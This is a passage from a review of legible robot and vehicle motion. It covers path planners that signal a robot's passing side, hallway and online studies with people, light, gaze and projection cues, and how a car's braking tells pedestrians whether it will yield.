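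Their replacement tracks the line from the robot to each person in front of it. This line makes a half turn during a complete head-on pass. The planner favours paths that turn these lines furthest in either direction over the next second. In the first row of the table, the line turns about 11° in the first second and 79° in the next. Changing sides late would undo much of the turn, so the planner avoids it. The planner kept significantly farther from people than the planners they compared it with, at similar efficiency. But it loses much of the early exaggeration, because the line turns little while the person is far away.

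### Adding legibility to the planner's cost

A robot also has to reach its destination. Goyal and colleagues combine the two aims in one sum:

$$J = a_F J_F + a_L J_L$$

The functional cost $J_F$ covers safety, efficiency and obstacles. The legibility cost $J_L$ is lower when the robot's next movements would make a pedestrian surer of its true intent $g^*$:

$$J_L = -w_t\,P(g^* \mid \text{motion})$$

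The weights $a_F$ and $a_L$ set the trade-off, and $w_t$ shrinks over time so that early clarity counts most. In the planner, the first of ten steps has ten times the weight of the last.

The planner uses model predictive control: it plans a short way ahead, carries out the beginning of the plan, then replans. Goyal and colleagues' version evaluates 250 possible movements over the next 3 seconds, and does this 20 times a second. Their robot normally moves at 0.33 m/s, so the robot and a pedestrian walking at 1 m/s together cover about 4 m in 3 seconds. If they are much farther apart than that, the planner has no encounter to prepare for, because they would not meet within the 3 seconds it covers.

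Unlike the trust region in the previous section, which puts a fixed cap on a path's cost, this sum penalizes exaggeration without capping it. Because safety is also a term in the sum, a designer who sets $a_L$ high enough could get a robot that passes closer to people to signal its intent more clearly. A minimum distance imposed outside the sum would prevent this.

Goyal and colleagues forecast the pedestrian's movement by assuming she keeps her present speed and direction whatever the robot does. In this forecast, a clear signal never makes her move over sooner, so it never lowers $J_F$, and the designer has to reward clarity separately. If the forecast included her reaction, the robot might signal early even with $a_L$ at zero, because this would get it past her faster. Adding a legibility term would then mean the designer valued the robot's being understood for more than the time it saved.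 With a constant-velocity forecast, the designer could have included the term for that reason or only to save time.

*Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024) adds legibility to an ordinary local planner, the part of a robot's software that steers it over the next few seconds. The planner works out the path the robot would take to each possible goal, then rewards movement in the direction of the path to the right goal and penalises movement in the direction of the others. It recalculates as the robot moves, so it can adapt when the scene changes.

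This is easy to add to existing software, but it does not show which side the robot will pass on, because the intent is still a destination, such as a restaurant table. The other terms in the cost function must also limit the effect of the direction term. In the hall with exits at (2, 6) and (−2, 6), a robot heading for the right-hand exit gets the best direction score at the start by turning 90 degrees to the right, which brings it no closer to the end of the hall where the exits are.

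### Pedestrians who aren't paying attention

The probability in $J_L$ depends on how closely the pedestrian is watching, which Goyal and colleagues represent with the inattention parameter $\lambda$ from the previous section:

$$P(g^* \mid \text{motion}) = \frac{\exp(-C(g^*)/\lambda)}{\sum_g \exp(-C(g)/\lambda)}$$

$C(g)$ is the cost of the robot's motion if its intent is $g$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the pedestrian becomes certain of whichever intent has the lowest cost. As $\lambda$ grows, all intents come to seem equally likely to her.

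To apply this to passing sides, Goyal and colleagues place an artificial goal on each side of the corridor's end. Say the end is 5 m away and the goals are 0.5 m to the left and right of it. After the robot has moved 1 m forward and 0.3 m to the right, it is only 7.4 cm closer to the right-hand goal than to the left-hand one. How much the pedestrian learns from this depends heavily on $\lambda$:

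| $\lambda$ | Belief that the robot will go right | Gain from one more centimetre of difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 68% | 2.2 percentage points |
| 1 | 52% | 0.25 percentage points |

With the same weights, the planner therefore gains most from exaggerating its motion when the pedestrian is moderately distracted. An attentive pedestrian already knows the side, and a very distracted one would hardly notice the difference. But Goyal and colleagues expected vivid cues to help distracted people in particular. To make the motion more vivid at high $\lambda$, the designer would also have to raise $a_L$.

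A given value of $\lambda$ also has no fixed meaning. In the hall with two exits, $\lambda = 1$ described an attentive observer, but here an observer with the same value is almost guessing, because the two passing sides differ by centimetres instead of metres. A designer would have to fit the value to each kind of encounter, and the robot would have to estimate it for a stranger within a few seconds. Goyal and colleagues leave automatic adjustment of $\lambda$ to future work.

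The parameter also weakens all evidence equally, but someone looking at her phone may miss the robot's first movement and then look up and see the next one clearly. For her, a robot that keeps to its chosen side may be easier to read than one that makes a large early swerve and then straightens out.

Planners can also account for where a person is looking. Taylor and colleagues (2022) built visibility into legible navigation, and Amirian and colleagues drew on that work in Legibot. When Legibot scores the clarity of a path, it ignores any part outside the observer's assumed 120-degree field of view. It also adds a penalty that is zero when the robot is straight ahead of the observer, 0.76 at the edge of her view and almost 1 when it is behind her. The penalty steers the robot into view, which may lengthen its path. The robot also has to track the direction of her head with a camera.

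In its restaurant scenario, Legibot chooses the robot's path for the customer waiting for the delivery, who is a user. Other diners are bystanders and may find that path harder to interpret. Amirian and colleagues cite a restaurant study in which personalised paths helped the intended observer infer the robot's goal but could make things worse for others.

### Several people at once

Bastarache and colleagues designed a planner for encounters with several people. For each person, it draws a line through her position at right angles to the robot's direction of travel towards its goal. The middle of the line is a collision zone, and the parts on either side are the passing sides. The line moves with her, so the robot's "goals" move too. The designer can also give the customary side a higher starting probability.

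Their planner gives legibility less weight as the passing side becomes clearer. When both sides seem equally likely, it puts about 96% of the weight on legibility and the rest on predictability. When the probabilities differ by 24 percentage points, it weighs the two equally, and from a difference of 50 points it aims only for predictability. A robot that is already clearly going to pass on the left therefore doesn't swerve further left to show its intent.

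When several people are nearby, the planner scores each possible movement for every person and compares the movements by their lowest scores. Suppose one movement scores 0.95 for one person and 0.45 for another, while a second movement scores 0.70 and 0.65. The first has the better average, but the planner chooses the second because it leaves nobody as badly informed. The drawback is that one person in an awkward position can determine the robot's path for everyone.

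Bastarache and colleagues compared their planner in simulation with Social Momentum and with ORCA, a collision-avoidance method that changes each agent's velocity as little as possible. The table gives averages over 100 encounters of each type:

| Planner | Extra distance, collision course | Closest distance, collision course | Extra distance, already clear | Closest distance, already clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
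| ORCA | 0.09 m | 0.06 m | 0.08 m | 0.66 m |
| Social Momentum | 0.20 m | 0.26 m | 0.14 m | 0.96 m |
| Bastarache and colleagues | 0.25 m | 0.36 m | 0.09 m | 0.70 m |

On a collision course, both legible planners took longer paths than ORCA and left more room. When the paths did not conflict, Social Momentum still made a detour, while the planner by Bastarache and colleagues went almost straight.

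These results are good evidence about distance but weak evidence about legibility. The simulated pedestrians ran ORCA and did not infer anything. The planner scored significantly better on legibility than the alternatives when the encounter was ambiguous, but Bastarache and colleagues calculated the scores with essentially the same observer model that the planner optimises. They acknowledge that the next step should be a study with people.

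### Who moves over, and when to settle on a side

Two rows of the Social Momentum table have an $L$ of 0.8. In the first, the robot and the pedestrian each drift sideways at 0.2 m/s. In the last, the robot goes straight and the pedestrian drifts at 0.4 m/s. The passing side is equally clear in both rows and the clearance is almost the same, but in the last row only the pedestrian moves aside. A planner can therefore be legible and still leave all the avoiding to the pedestrian.

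According to Goyal and colleagues, Geldenbott and Leung address this by combining legibility with a fair division of the avoidance effort. The designer then has to decide what is fair. An equal split may be too much to ask of someone on crutches, and a robot that does more than half of the avoiding will usually arrive later.

Planners also differ in how firmly they commit to a side. Cathcart and colleagues, whose work Goyal and colleagues summarise, use a model of how opinions form to make the robot commit quickly and visibly to one side, which breaks the deadlock when neither party has shown a preference. However, a firmly committed robot may fail to give way if the pedestrian has already started towards the same side.

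Goyal and colleagues' 2026 comparison includes a fixed planner and an adaptive one. The fixed planner picks a side at random before the encounter and keeps to it. The adaptive planner estimates from the pedestrian's movement which side she is likely to take, then signals the opposite one. This leaves her more choice, but the signal depends on the accuracy of the estimate, and if she wavers, the robot may waver too. In their hallway study, people rated the adaptive planner as more competent.

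*SHINE* (2024) also lets the robot change sides. In one test, a person moved to avoid the robot on one side and then switched to the other, and the robot smoothly switched too. The planner chooses in a similar way whether to pass before or after someone, which matters when paths cross at an angle. In real-world tests, the robot passed after the person in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for an earlier planner, Guidance-MPCC.

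A robot can signal this choice through speed alone. Suppose a robot and a pedestrian are each 3 m from the point where their paths cross at right angles, and both are moving at 1 m/s. $L$ about their midpoint is 0, so they will collide. If the robot slows to 0.8 m/s, $L$ becomes −0.3 and the pedestrian will pass first. If it speeds up to 1.2 m/s, $L$ becomes 0.3 and the robot will pass first. With a planner that habitually slows down, the robot takes longer, but the pedestrian doesn't have to change her pace.

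### Learned planners

Researchers wrote the legibility rules in all these planners by hand. Software can also learn how to move from examples or by trial and error, but learning to avoid collisions doesn't necessarily make a robot legible. Bastarache and colleagues tested two planners trained by deep reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method. On a collision course, these planners swerved later and more sharply than the legible planners, and at a simulated T-junction they took roundabout paths.

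Other researchers train the software for legibility directly. SLOT-V learns an observer model from robot paths that people have labelled. Bronars and colleagues instead learn legible paths from human demonstrations. Amirian and colleagues object that collecting labelled legible paths isn't always practical. Reinforcement learning can replace the labels with feedback from an imaginary observer, but Amirian and colleagues note that this approach has yet to generalise to new real-world scenes. The robot may also learn to be clear to the imaginary observer rather than to people.

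The 2025 diffusion method from the previous section uses a model of the observer that ignores speed. It would therefore miss the signal in the crossing example, where the robot shows that it is giving way just by slowing down.

Examples of people walking near robots are also scarce. Mavrogiannis and colleagues add in *Winding Through* that researchers don't yet understand well how people respond to robots, and that the novelty of meeting one often affects how they react. A planner trained on first encounters might therefore learn from people who stop and stare, and do worse once people are used to the robot. A learned planner's strategy can also be hard to work out, so an operator may not be able to check in advance which side it will favour or whether it relies on people getting out of its way.

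## Laboratory experiments: people near mobile robots

The planners in the last two sections are designed to produce motion that is clear to a mathematical model of an observer. To check whether people also found the motion clear, researchers first showed them videos of a reaching movement and asked which object it was aimed at. Later experiments instead put people in a hallway with a moving robot.

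### Guessing the goal from a video

Dragan and Srinivasa ran the first test of their formalism online with 432 people. In each video, one of three characters reached for one of two objects standing close together. The characters were a simulated dot, the robot HERB and a human, whose head the researchers cropped out so that viewers couldn't use gaze to identify the target. Each character reached directly for the target in some videos and in others followed an exaggerated path that swung away from the other object.

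Some viewers rated predictability. They knew the target, drew the path they expected, then watched a reach and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched their drawing. The direct reach scored 0.8 points higher on average than the exaggerated one. It scored higher for the dot and the human but not for HERB, whose exaggerated reach matched expectations at least as well. The interviews described earlier suggest that people had no shared idea of how HERB would reach for a bottle.

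Other viewers stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the target. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. Viewers averaged 6.75 for the exaggerated reach and 5.73 for the direct reach, compared with an expected 2.5 for guessing at a random moment. So they read the direct reach reasonably well too, and the type of reach accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores. The exaggerated reach had a weaker advantage with the human character. Viewers who answered were usually right, but they took longer to decide, perhaps because even a slightly odd human movement makes people hesitate.

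Dragan and Srinivasa also tested when exaggeration stops helping. They made seven paths for the dot, from the direct one to one with a very loose cap on its cost, and collected 297 usable responses. Scores rose until the cap reached 40 (in the units of their cost function) and then levelled off. The researchers had expected them to fall, and the timing of the answers suggested why they didn't. With the loosest cap, 320, most people either stopped the video almost at once or waited until the end. Those who answered after the first big swerve never saw the strange middle part of the path.

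In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a path before naming the goal and rating their confidence. Confidence, with a penalty for wrong answers, was higher at a cap of 40 than for the direct path or the most exaggerated one. An extreme swerve can therefore get a quick correct answer from someone who then stops watching, but leave someone who keeps watching unsure. A pedestrian in a corridor has to keep watching because she still has to get past the robot.

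The 2014 paper calls two of these results significant but gives p-values of 0.28 for the human's direct reach and 0.45 for confidence in the follow-up, neither of which is significant. The 0.45 is probably a misprint, since the t-value beside it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. Dragan and Srinivasa also called the drop in confidence significant in 2013.

### Do the formulas agree with people?

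An experiment comparing two reaching movements can show that one is clearer, but not that the formula used to generate them is a good measure of clarity in general. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, used the same set of robot-arm movements to compare ten scoring formulas from six papers. They designed the movements by hand so that no formula would score paths it had generated.

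In the main test, 640 online viewers saw an arm reach for one of three coloured objects. The researchers showed the first 25%, 50% and 75% of each reach, as well as the whole movement. They measured legibility as the share of viewers who named the right object, then checked how well each formula's scores correlated with that share. Most correlations had a magnitude of around 0.5. The formula with the highest correlation already uses people's live guesses as part of its score.

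Some of this agreement may be due only to how much of the reach people saw. Longer clips are easier to guess from, so any score that rises as the reach continues will partly track people's answers, whatever the shape of the path. Wallkotter and colleagues give the same explanation for why the formulas that penalised length correlated negatively with legibility.

Wallkotter and colleagues also showed 102 people the first half of two simulated reaches from three angles. The angle changed how many people guessed correctly, but most of the formulas don't account for it. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula wrongly rated the straight reach as more legible. Two reaches are too few to reject a formula, and Wallkotter and colleagues didn't tune any of the formulas to the scene. But a high score from a robot's own observer model is weak evidence that people understand the robot, and this also applies to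 the legibility scores that Bastarache and colleagues reported from their simulations.

### A robot crossing the viewer's path

Researchers have also tested whether people feel safer near a mobile robot whose motion they can read. In *Influence of Legibility on Perceived Safety in a Virtual Human-Robot Path Crossing*, Lichtenthäler, Lorenz and Kirsch (2012) showed participants first-person videos of a robot crossing their path under two navigation algorithms. They found that the legibility and perceived safety of common navigation methods were rather low. In a companion simulator study, *Increasing Perceived Value Between Human and Robots*, Lichtenthäler, Lorenz and colleagues found that navigation software designed to take account of people raised the value participants placed on the robot's behaviour.

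These studies link legibility with feeling safe, but they don't isolate its effect. Software that takes account of people may also keep the robot farther away from them, which could make them feel safer even if they understood the robot no better. The group's definition of legibility also differs from Dragan and Srinivasa's, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Participants who watched videos also didn't have to move out of the robot's way.

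### Walking towards a robot

Goyal and colleagues avoid the last problem in their two studies. They built a hallway 2 m wide and 5.8 m long out of room dividers, and had 45 people walk up and down it while a Hello Robot Stretch 2 drove the other way. They asked the participants to play factory inspectors who had to put coloured stickers on a pad at each end, and told them that the robot was recording the colours. Each trial had six crossings and lasted about 80 seconds. Each participant did five trials, one with each of five planners, in a balanced order.

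Social Momentum and the fixed and adaptive planners described in the previous section signalled which side the robot would pass on. A fourth planner made the robot's destination clear, which in a hallway means driving straight toward the far end, and the last had no legibility term. After each trial, participants rated the robot's competence and their own discomfort on nine-point scales. The last two columns of the table come from the recorded movements.

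| Planner | Competence | Discomfort | Time by which the conflict was resolved before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Adaptive passing side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Fixed passing side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 18% |
| No legibility term | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 9% |

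People rated Social Momentum and the adaptive planner as significantly more competent than the other three. The destination planner had the lowest average competence rating, but it didn't differ significantly from the fixed planner or the one without legibility. Discomfort was low with all five planners and differed significantly only between the adaptive planner and each of the fixed and destination planners.

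Goyal and colleagues also measured each person's average acceleration, which is higher when someone keeps speeding up and slowing down. It was highest with the destination planner, and significantly lower with all three passing-side planners than with either the destination planner or the planner without legibility. People also felt more frustrated with the destination planner than with the two adaptive methods, and reported more mental and physical effort. One participant complained that it "ignored my location".

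This is fairly good evidence for the claim in the previous section that passing side matters more than destination, at least in a narrow hallway. But the destination planner could add little information here, because the robot went to the other end every time and participants already knew that it would. A lobby with several exits would be a fairer test. The researchers also tuned each planner separately, so some of the differences may come from the tuning.

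### Clearer, or just more accommodating?

One survey item, which comes close to the definition of legibility, asked people how far they agreed that "I was quickly and accurately able to tell where the robot wants to go". The answers didn't differ significantly between the five planners, which is awkward for a study of legibility. The wording may explain this, since "where the robot wants to go" sounds like a question about its destination. Or the planners may have changed how people walked without making them feel that they understood the robot any better.

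Goyal and colleagues then looked for signs of understanding in the recorded movements, in an analysis they describe as exploratory. At each moment, they calculated how close the robot and the person would come if both kept their current speed and direction. They counted the conflict as resolved from the moment this distance rose above 0.8 m and stayed there until the two passed. People walked at about 1.1 m/s and the robot normally moved at 0.33 m/s, so 1.63 seconds before passing they were a little over 2 m apart. The 0.08 seconds for the destination planner means that the predicted passing distance became comfortable only as the two drew level.

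The predicted distance depends on the robot's movement as well as the person's, so a robot that swerves early increases it even if the person is walking straight ahead and hasn't noticed anything. Goyal and colleagues nevertheless take an earlier resolution to mean that the person worked out the robot's passing side earlier. Social Momentum, which had the longest resolution time, also made the widest and earliest swerves.

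The measure of the robot's share of the avoidance compares what each party did with what would have happened if that party had kept its previous velocity, then divides the reduction in conflict between them. The robot did the most avoiding under Social Momentum and the least under the destination planner. People may therefore have liked Social Momentum because they could read the robot's motion, or because the robot got out of their way. The robot's share was always below a quarter, perhaps partly because it was so slow.

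The fixed planner helps to separate these explanations, because it signalled a side clearly regardless of which side the person preferred. Overall, the person and robot passed on the customary side in 69% of encounters. With the fixed planner they did so in only 51%, yet people walked more smoothly and the conflict was resolved earlier than with the destination planner or the planner without legibility. So the benefit can't come only from following the local convention. The fixed planner did slightly more of the avoiding than those two, however, so the other explanation may still account for part of the benefit.

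The fixed planner was legible, but participants rated it no more competent than the planner without legibility (both scored 5.05), and they complained that it didn't adapt to how they walked. These results suggest that an early signal helps people walk smoothly, but that they think better of the robot only when it also takes account of what they are doing.

The study doesn't report whether the robot took longer to reach the end of the hallway with the more legible planners, so it can't show how much time a company would lose in exchange for the smoother walking.

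### When people are distracted

In Goyal and colleagues' second study, another 45 people walked up and down the same hallway while listening to a spoken passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. The robot planned its motion with Social Momentum, with the adaptive planner or without a legibility term. The task seems to have distracted people, since they reported about twice as much mental demand as participants in the first study and walked more slowly, at 0.96 m/s compared with 1.11 m/s.

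Their ratings no longer differed between the planners, but their movements still did to some extent. Average acceleration was significantly lower with Social Momentum than without legibility. It was also lower with the adaptive planner, but not significantly. Goyal and colleagues had predicted that legible motion would help distracted people more than attentive ones, but the benefit was about the same in both groups.

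An exploratory analysis suggested that the benefit was larger for people who walked faster. Among distracted people, the gap in acceleration between Social Momentum and the planner without legibility was 0.12 m/s² at the 25th percentile of walking speed and 0.25 m/s² at the 75th. This makes sense because faster walkers have less time to recover from a wrong guess.

The resolution times are harder to explain. They were longer than in the first study with all three planners: 2.35 seconds compared with 1.63 for Social Momentum, 1.78 compared with 1.16 for the adaptive planner, and 0.81 compared with 0.28 without legibility. If this measure shows how early people understood the robot, then people answering questions on a phone understood it earlier than people watching where they were going. Slower walking would lengthen the times by only about 12%. Distracted people may have picked a side early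 and stuck to it. The measure seems to reflect something besides comprehension.

The attentive group came from the first study, so participants weren't randomly assigned to be distracted or attentive. The distracted participants also heard a gong when the robot was ready to set off, a warning that most phone users don't get. The results show that early, clear motion can help a distracted person who knows a robot is coming.

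### Turn signals

A robot can also signal with lamps, a projector or a head. A turn signal seems the obvious choice, since people know it from cars. *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (2018) describes a test in which a robot with LED turn signals met people in a hallway 1.85 m wide. To be sure that people were reacting to the lamps and not to the motion, the researchers arranged the encounter so that the robot would block people who ignored the lamps. The robot always moved to its left, which blocks a person who moves to the right, as people usually do. It began its turn only 2.75 m from the person, too late for them to change course.

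The signal didn't help because the participants didn't understand it. A lamp flashing on one side of a robot might mean that the robot is going that way or that the person should. On a road, lanes and driving lessons make the meaning clear, but people in a hallway have neither to guide them.

Fernandez, John and colleagues (2018), in *Passive Demonstrations of Light-Based Robot Signals for Improved Human Interpretability*, tried what they call a passive demonstration, in which the robot uses its light signal where a person can see it before they meet head-on, and nobody explains it. According to *Seeing Thru Walls* (2021), light signals made the robot's intent clearer in the 2018 study. Passive demonstration could work in an office where people see the same robot every day, but someone who first meets a robot as it comes round a corner won't have seen the demonstration.

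### Gaze and head turns

People often look where they are about to walk, so a robot with a head could do the same. Hart, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Using Human-Inspired Signals to Disambiguate Navigational Intentions*, compared such a gaze cue with an LED turn signal and found that people interpreted the gaze more easily. But in an experiment by May and colleagues, described in *Seeing Thru Walls*, people passing a robot were more comfortable with indicator lights than with robotic gaze, and understood the robot's intent better with the lights.

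The two results may depend on the particular head and lamps. The direction of gaze also matters. Fischer and colleagues, also cited in *Seeing Thru Walls*, found that people were more comfortable when a robot kept eye contact with them than when it looked towards its goal, although eye contact doesn't show where the robot is going. *Unclogging Our Arteries* (2019), an earlier version of the work by Hart and colleagues, cites a virtual-reality study in which characters looked participants in the eye as their paths crossed, with no significant effect on how well participants sorted out who would go where. A robot may therefore have to choose between reassuring a person by looking at her and showing her where it is going by looking that way.

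### Paths projected on the floor

A projector can show the robot's path directly. *Projecting Robot Navigation Paths* (2021) summarises an experiment by Watanabe and colleagues in which a robotic wheelchair projected a band of light along the route it was about to take down a hallway. When the wheelchair projected its route, people nearby kept walking instead of stopping and moved towards the walls earlier than when it did not.

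Chadalavada (2016), in *Human Robot Interaction for Autonomous Systems in Industrial Environments*, fitted a driverless forklift truck with an LED projector that showed its intended path on the floor. In related tests, the projection led people to choose a safer route around the vehicle. Average ratings were 53% higher with the projection when the vehicle drove straight and 65% higher when it turned suddenly. One would expect a larger gain for sudden turns, since the vehicle's earlier movement gives no hint of them.

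In an online experiment, 229 people watched videos of a robot that used projected arrows, flashing lights or no cue. They found the arrows more acceptable than the lights, and they found having no cue unacceptable.

Projections are one of the better-supported cues because they change how people act around the robot, not just what they say about it. But these changes can be unwelcome, since someone who moves to the wall earlier because a machine has lit up the middle of the floor has understood the projection but is doing more of the avoiding. None of these studies shows whether the wheelchair or the forklift also gave up any space.

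### Cues compared on one robot

*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared several cues on one robot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot. Online, 210 people each watched ten short clips in which the robot was about to turn, cross, pass someone or start moving. They predicted what it would do next and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

| Cue | Correct predictions | Average confidence |
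|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 4.7 |
| Body movement, such as leaning or crouching | 44% | 4.2 |
| Lights | 58% | Not stated |
| Spoken phrase | 82% | Above 5.5 |
| Written phrase | 88% | Above 5.5 |

People were right three times as often with body movement, but slightly less confident. Legible motion should also make people confident, so body movement was only partly successful. People were no more accurate with a combination of consistent cues than with a single explicit cue. Trust did not differ significantly between the cues.

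The table overstates how well words work. Participants saw a diagram explaining the cues before they began, and the display "TURNING LEFT" nearly matched one of the answers on their list. The comparison is also unfair to motion. Participants chose from five actions and "Other", so 14% is no better than guessing, which suggests that the robot's path in these clips revealed almost nothing about what it would do. Cohen and colleagues hadn't optimised the body movements to be legible either.

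Most research on added cues has the same problem. It compares a lamp, head or projector with ordinary motion rather than with a robot that already moves over early to show its passing side. It can therefore show that a cue improves on ordinary motion, but not that a robot with legible motion still needs one. Some evidence also suggests that people near mobile robots rely mainly on the robot's movement and may ignore lights and sounds altogether.

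### How far the results carry over

Goyal and colleagues recruited participants for their first study through university mailing lists. The participants' average age was 22, and they rated their familiarity with robotics at 3.7 out of 5. Online samples are usually older and more varied, but their participants only watch the robot. Neither kind of sample provides much evidence of how a six-year-old or someone with a walking frame would get past it.

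Each participant in the first hallway study also met the robot head-on about 30 times in under 40 minutes and knew why it was there. A bystander may meet a robot only once and not know what it is doing. Practice probably makes any consistent cue look easier to understand than it would be at first sight, and could also hide differences between planners because people learn to cope with the bad ones.

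The robot moved at less than a third of walking pace. Goyal and colleagues chose this speed for safety and say that it is realistic for robots in offices, hospitals and supermarkets. But people can easily avoid a slow robot even when they can't easily tell where it is going. If the robot moved as fast as the participants, they would have about a third less time to settle which side to pass on, and early signals might matter more than they did in this study. The larger benefit for fast walkers also suggests this, although a fast robot might frighten people even when its intended path is obvious.

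All the hallway encounters involved one robot and one person. When several people approach, the robot may have to move towards one of them to make room for another, so it has no single passing side to signal. Goyal and colleagues are now moving their system into an academic building to test it with crowds.

Finally, people who have signed a consent form and put on a tracking helmet know that someone is watching the robot, and they can reasonably assume it won't be allowed to hurt them. They may walk closer to it than they would to an unfamiliar robot on the street, and they have a reason to pay attention to it. Viewers in video studies have even more reason to pay attention, because they are asked to work out what the robot will do next. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that online videos may overestimate how well explicit signals work in person.

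## Experiments: vehicle speed and braking as signals

A robot in a hallway can show which side it will pass on by moving to that side. A car approaching a crossing has little room to move over, and the pedestrian needs to know whether it will yield. The car can signal this through its speed and braking, but braking earlier than necessary delays its passengers.

### What a pedestrian can see

The most basic cues are the car's distance $D$ and speed $v$. Together they give the time to arrival, $\tau = D/v$, which is how long the car would take to reach the pedestrian at its current speed. A car 40 m away at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) has a time to arrival of 2.9 seconds.

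Pedestrians don't decide when to cross by time to arrival alone. When two cars have the same time to arrival, the faster one is farther away, and Pekkanen, Giles and colleagues (2021), in *Variable-Drift Diffusion Models of Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions*, found that people started crossing earlier in front of the faster car. When cars yield, people tend to start earlier in front of the slower one instead. According to *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024), pedestrians take a low speed as a sign of yielding, especially when the car is close.

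A pedestrian may also notice the car decelerating, moving sideways within its lane, or pitching forward as it brakes. Deceleration is hard to see from the front. If a car 60 m away at 50 km/h starts braking at 1.6 m/s², then a second later it is only 0.8 m farther from the pedestrian than if it had kept its speed, and looks less than 2% smaller. Moving 0.8 m sideways would shift it by nearly half its own width.

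### The cost of braking early

A car travelling at speed $v$ needs a steady deceleration of $v^2/2D$ to stop within a distance $D$. At 50 km/h, a car that starts braking 40 m before the crossing needs 2.4 m/s², and one that starts at 60 m needs 1.6 m/s². Times in the table start when the car is 60 m away. In the last row, the car brakes hard at once, rolls for 20 m at 18 km/h and then brakes to a halt.

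| Braking | Deceleration | Braking starts | Speed 40 m from the crossing | Car stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 40 m | 2.4 m/s² | 1.4 s | 50 km/h | 7.2 s |
| From 60 m | 1.6 m/s² | 0 s | 41 km/h | 8.6 s |
| From 60 m, hard, then rolling | 2.4 m/s² | 0 s | 35 km/h | 9.8 s |

Steady braking from 60 m starts the signal 1.4 seconds sooner and delays the stop by 1.4 seconds. These two times are equal at any starting speed. A car that brakes steadily to a halt averages half its starting speed, so braking over an extra 20 m adds twice the time the car would take to cover 20 m without braking. The hard early braking in the last row makes a stronger signal but delays the stop by 2.6 seconds.

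Whether anyone loses this time depends on when the pedestrian steps out. Suppose she needs 3 seconds to clear the car's path. If the car brakes late and she waits until it stops, it can drive on after 10.2 seconds. If it brakes early and she still waits for it to stop, it can't drive on until 11.6 seconds, so both lose 1.4 seconds. To avoid that loss, she has to step out at 7.2 seconds, when the early-braking car is 1.7 m from the crossing and still moving at 8 km/h. A confident adult might do that, but someone with a walking frame probably wouldn't, so the clearer signal of early braking could make the most cautious people wait longest.

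Braking early also delays the car when nobody wants to cross. A car that slowed for everyone standing near the kerb would lose 1.4 seconds for each person who was only waiting for a bus.

### How evidence builds up until she steps out

Markkula and colleagues have developed models in which a pedestrian accumulates evidence that it is safe to cross and steps out when the total reaches a threshold. Psychologists had used such models mainly for simple laboratory tasks, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. In the version by Pekkanen and colleagues, the evidence $A$ changes according to

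$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -\alpha A + s(t) + \text{noise}$$

where $s(t)$ is what the pedestrian sees at that moment, positive if it favours crossing and negative if it doesn't. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast old evidence fades. The noise makes the model predict a spread of crossing times instead of a single one.

What she sees enters the model as an adjusted time to arrival. With the values that Pekkanen and colleagues fitted to their first experiment, it is

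$$\bar{\tau} = \tau + 0.75\left(\frac{D}{v'} - \tau\right) + 0.59\,(\dot{\tau} + 1)$$

where $v'$ is the speed she expects of a typical car, set at 50 km/h, and $\dot{\tau}$ is how fast the time to arrival is changing. The evidence favours crossing when $\bar{\tau}$ is above 1.64 seconds.

The middle term accounts for distance. A car travelling at 25 km/h that is 4.6 seconds away is closer than the pedestrian would expect, so the model treats it as if it were only 2.9 seconds away. The last term accounts for braking. At constant speed, the time to arrival falls by one second per second and the term is zero. If a car brakes steadily to stop exactly where she stands, its time to arrival falls by only half a second per second, and the term adds 0.3 seconds.

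This model explains why people tend to cross in front of a yielding car either early or late, with few crossings in between. Early on, some pedestrians judge the gap large enough to cross whether or not the car yields. The time to arrival then keeps shrinking for a while even though the car is braking, so those who haven't crossed yet become less likely to. Shortly before the car stops, its time to arrival rises steeply and the rest cross.

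The rise comes sooner if the car stops farther back. If a car is going to stop a distance $d$ short of the pedestrian, its time to arrival starts rising once it is $2d$ away from her. In one pair of scenarios in the first experiment, a car started braking 63.6 m away at 50 km/h and stopped either 4 m or 8 m short:

| Stops short by | Deceleration | Shortest time to arrival | Time to arrival starts rising | Car stops |
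|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 1.62 m/s² | 2.2 s | 6.4 s | 8.6 s |
| 8 m | 1.73 m/s² | 3.0 s | 5.0 s | 8.0 s |

Stopping 4 m farther back requires only slightly harder braking and gives the late signal 1.4 seconds sooner. If the car drives off at the same moment in both cases, the extra 4 m puts it about 0.3 seconds behind by the time it is back at 50 km/h. By this calculation, stopping short makes the car's intention clear with much less lost travel time than braking 20 m earlier, provided there is room behind.

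The model also gives some reason to doubt that a signal helps simply by lasting longer. With the fitted $\alpha$ of 1.84 per second, evidence loses about 84% of its weight within a second. An extra 1.4 seconds of braking would then help mainly because the car is slower when the pedestrian decides, and hardly at all because she has watched it brake for longer. This depends on $\alpha$, however, and Pekkanen and colleagues warn that several of their fitted values are strongly correlated, so the data don't determine any one of them precisely.

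### How well the models fit

In Pekkanen and colleagues' first experiment, 20 people wearing virtual-reality headsets each did 16 trials, pressing a button when they felt safe to cross a road 5.85 m wide. They crossed sooner when the car stopped 8 m away than when it stopped 4 m away. Harder braking also lengthens the time to arrival, so this result alone doesn't show that they recognised the braking. But the model fitted better with the braking term than without it, which suggests that the longer time to arrival doesn't fully explain the earlier crossings.

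Pekkanen and colleagues see this as evidence of something like intent recognition, though they note that such recognition may be equivalent to estimating the car's acceleration. A pedestrian can notice that a car is slowing without inferring why.

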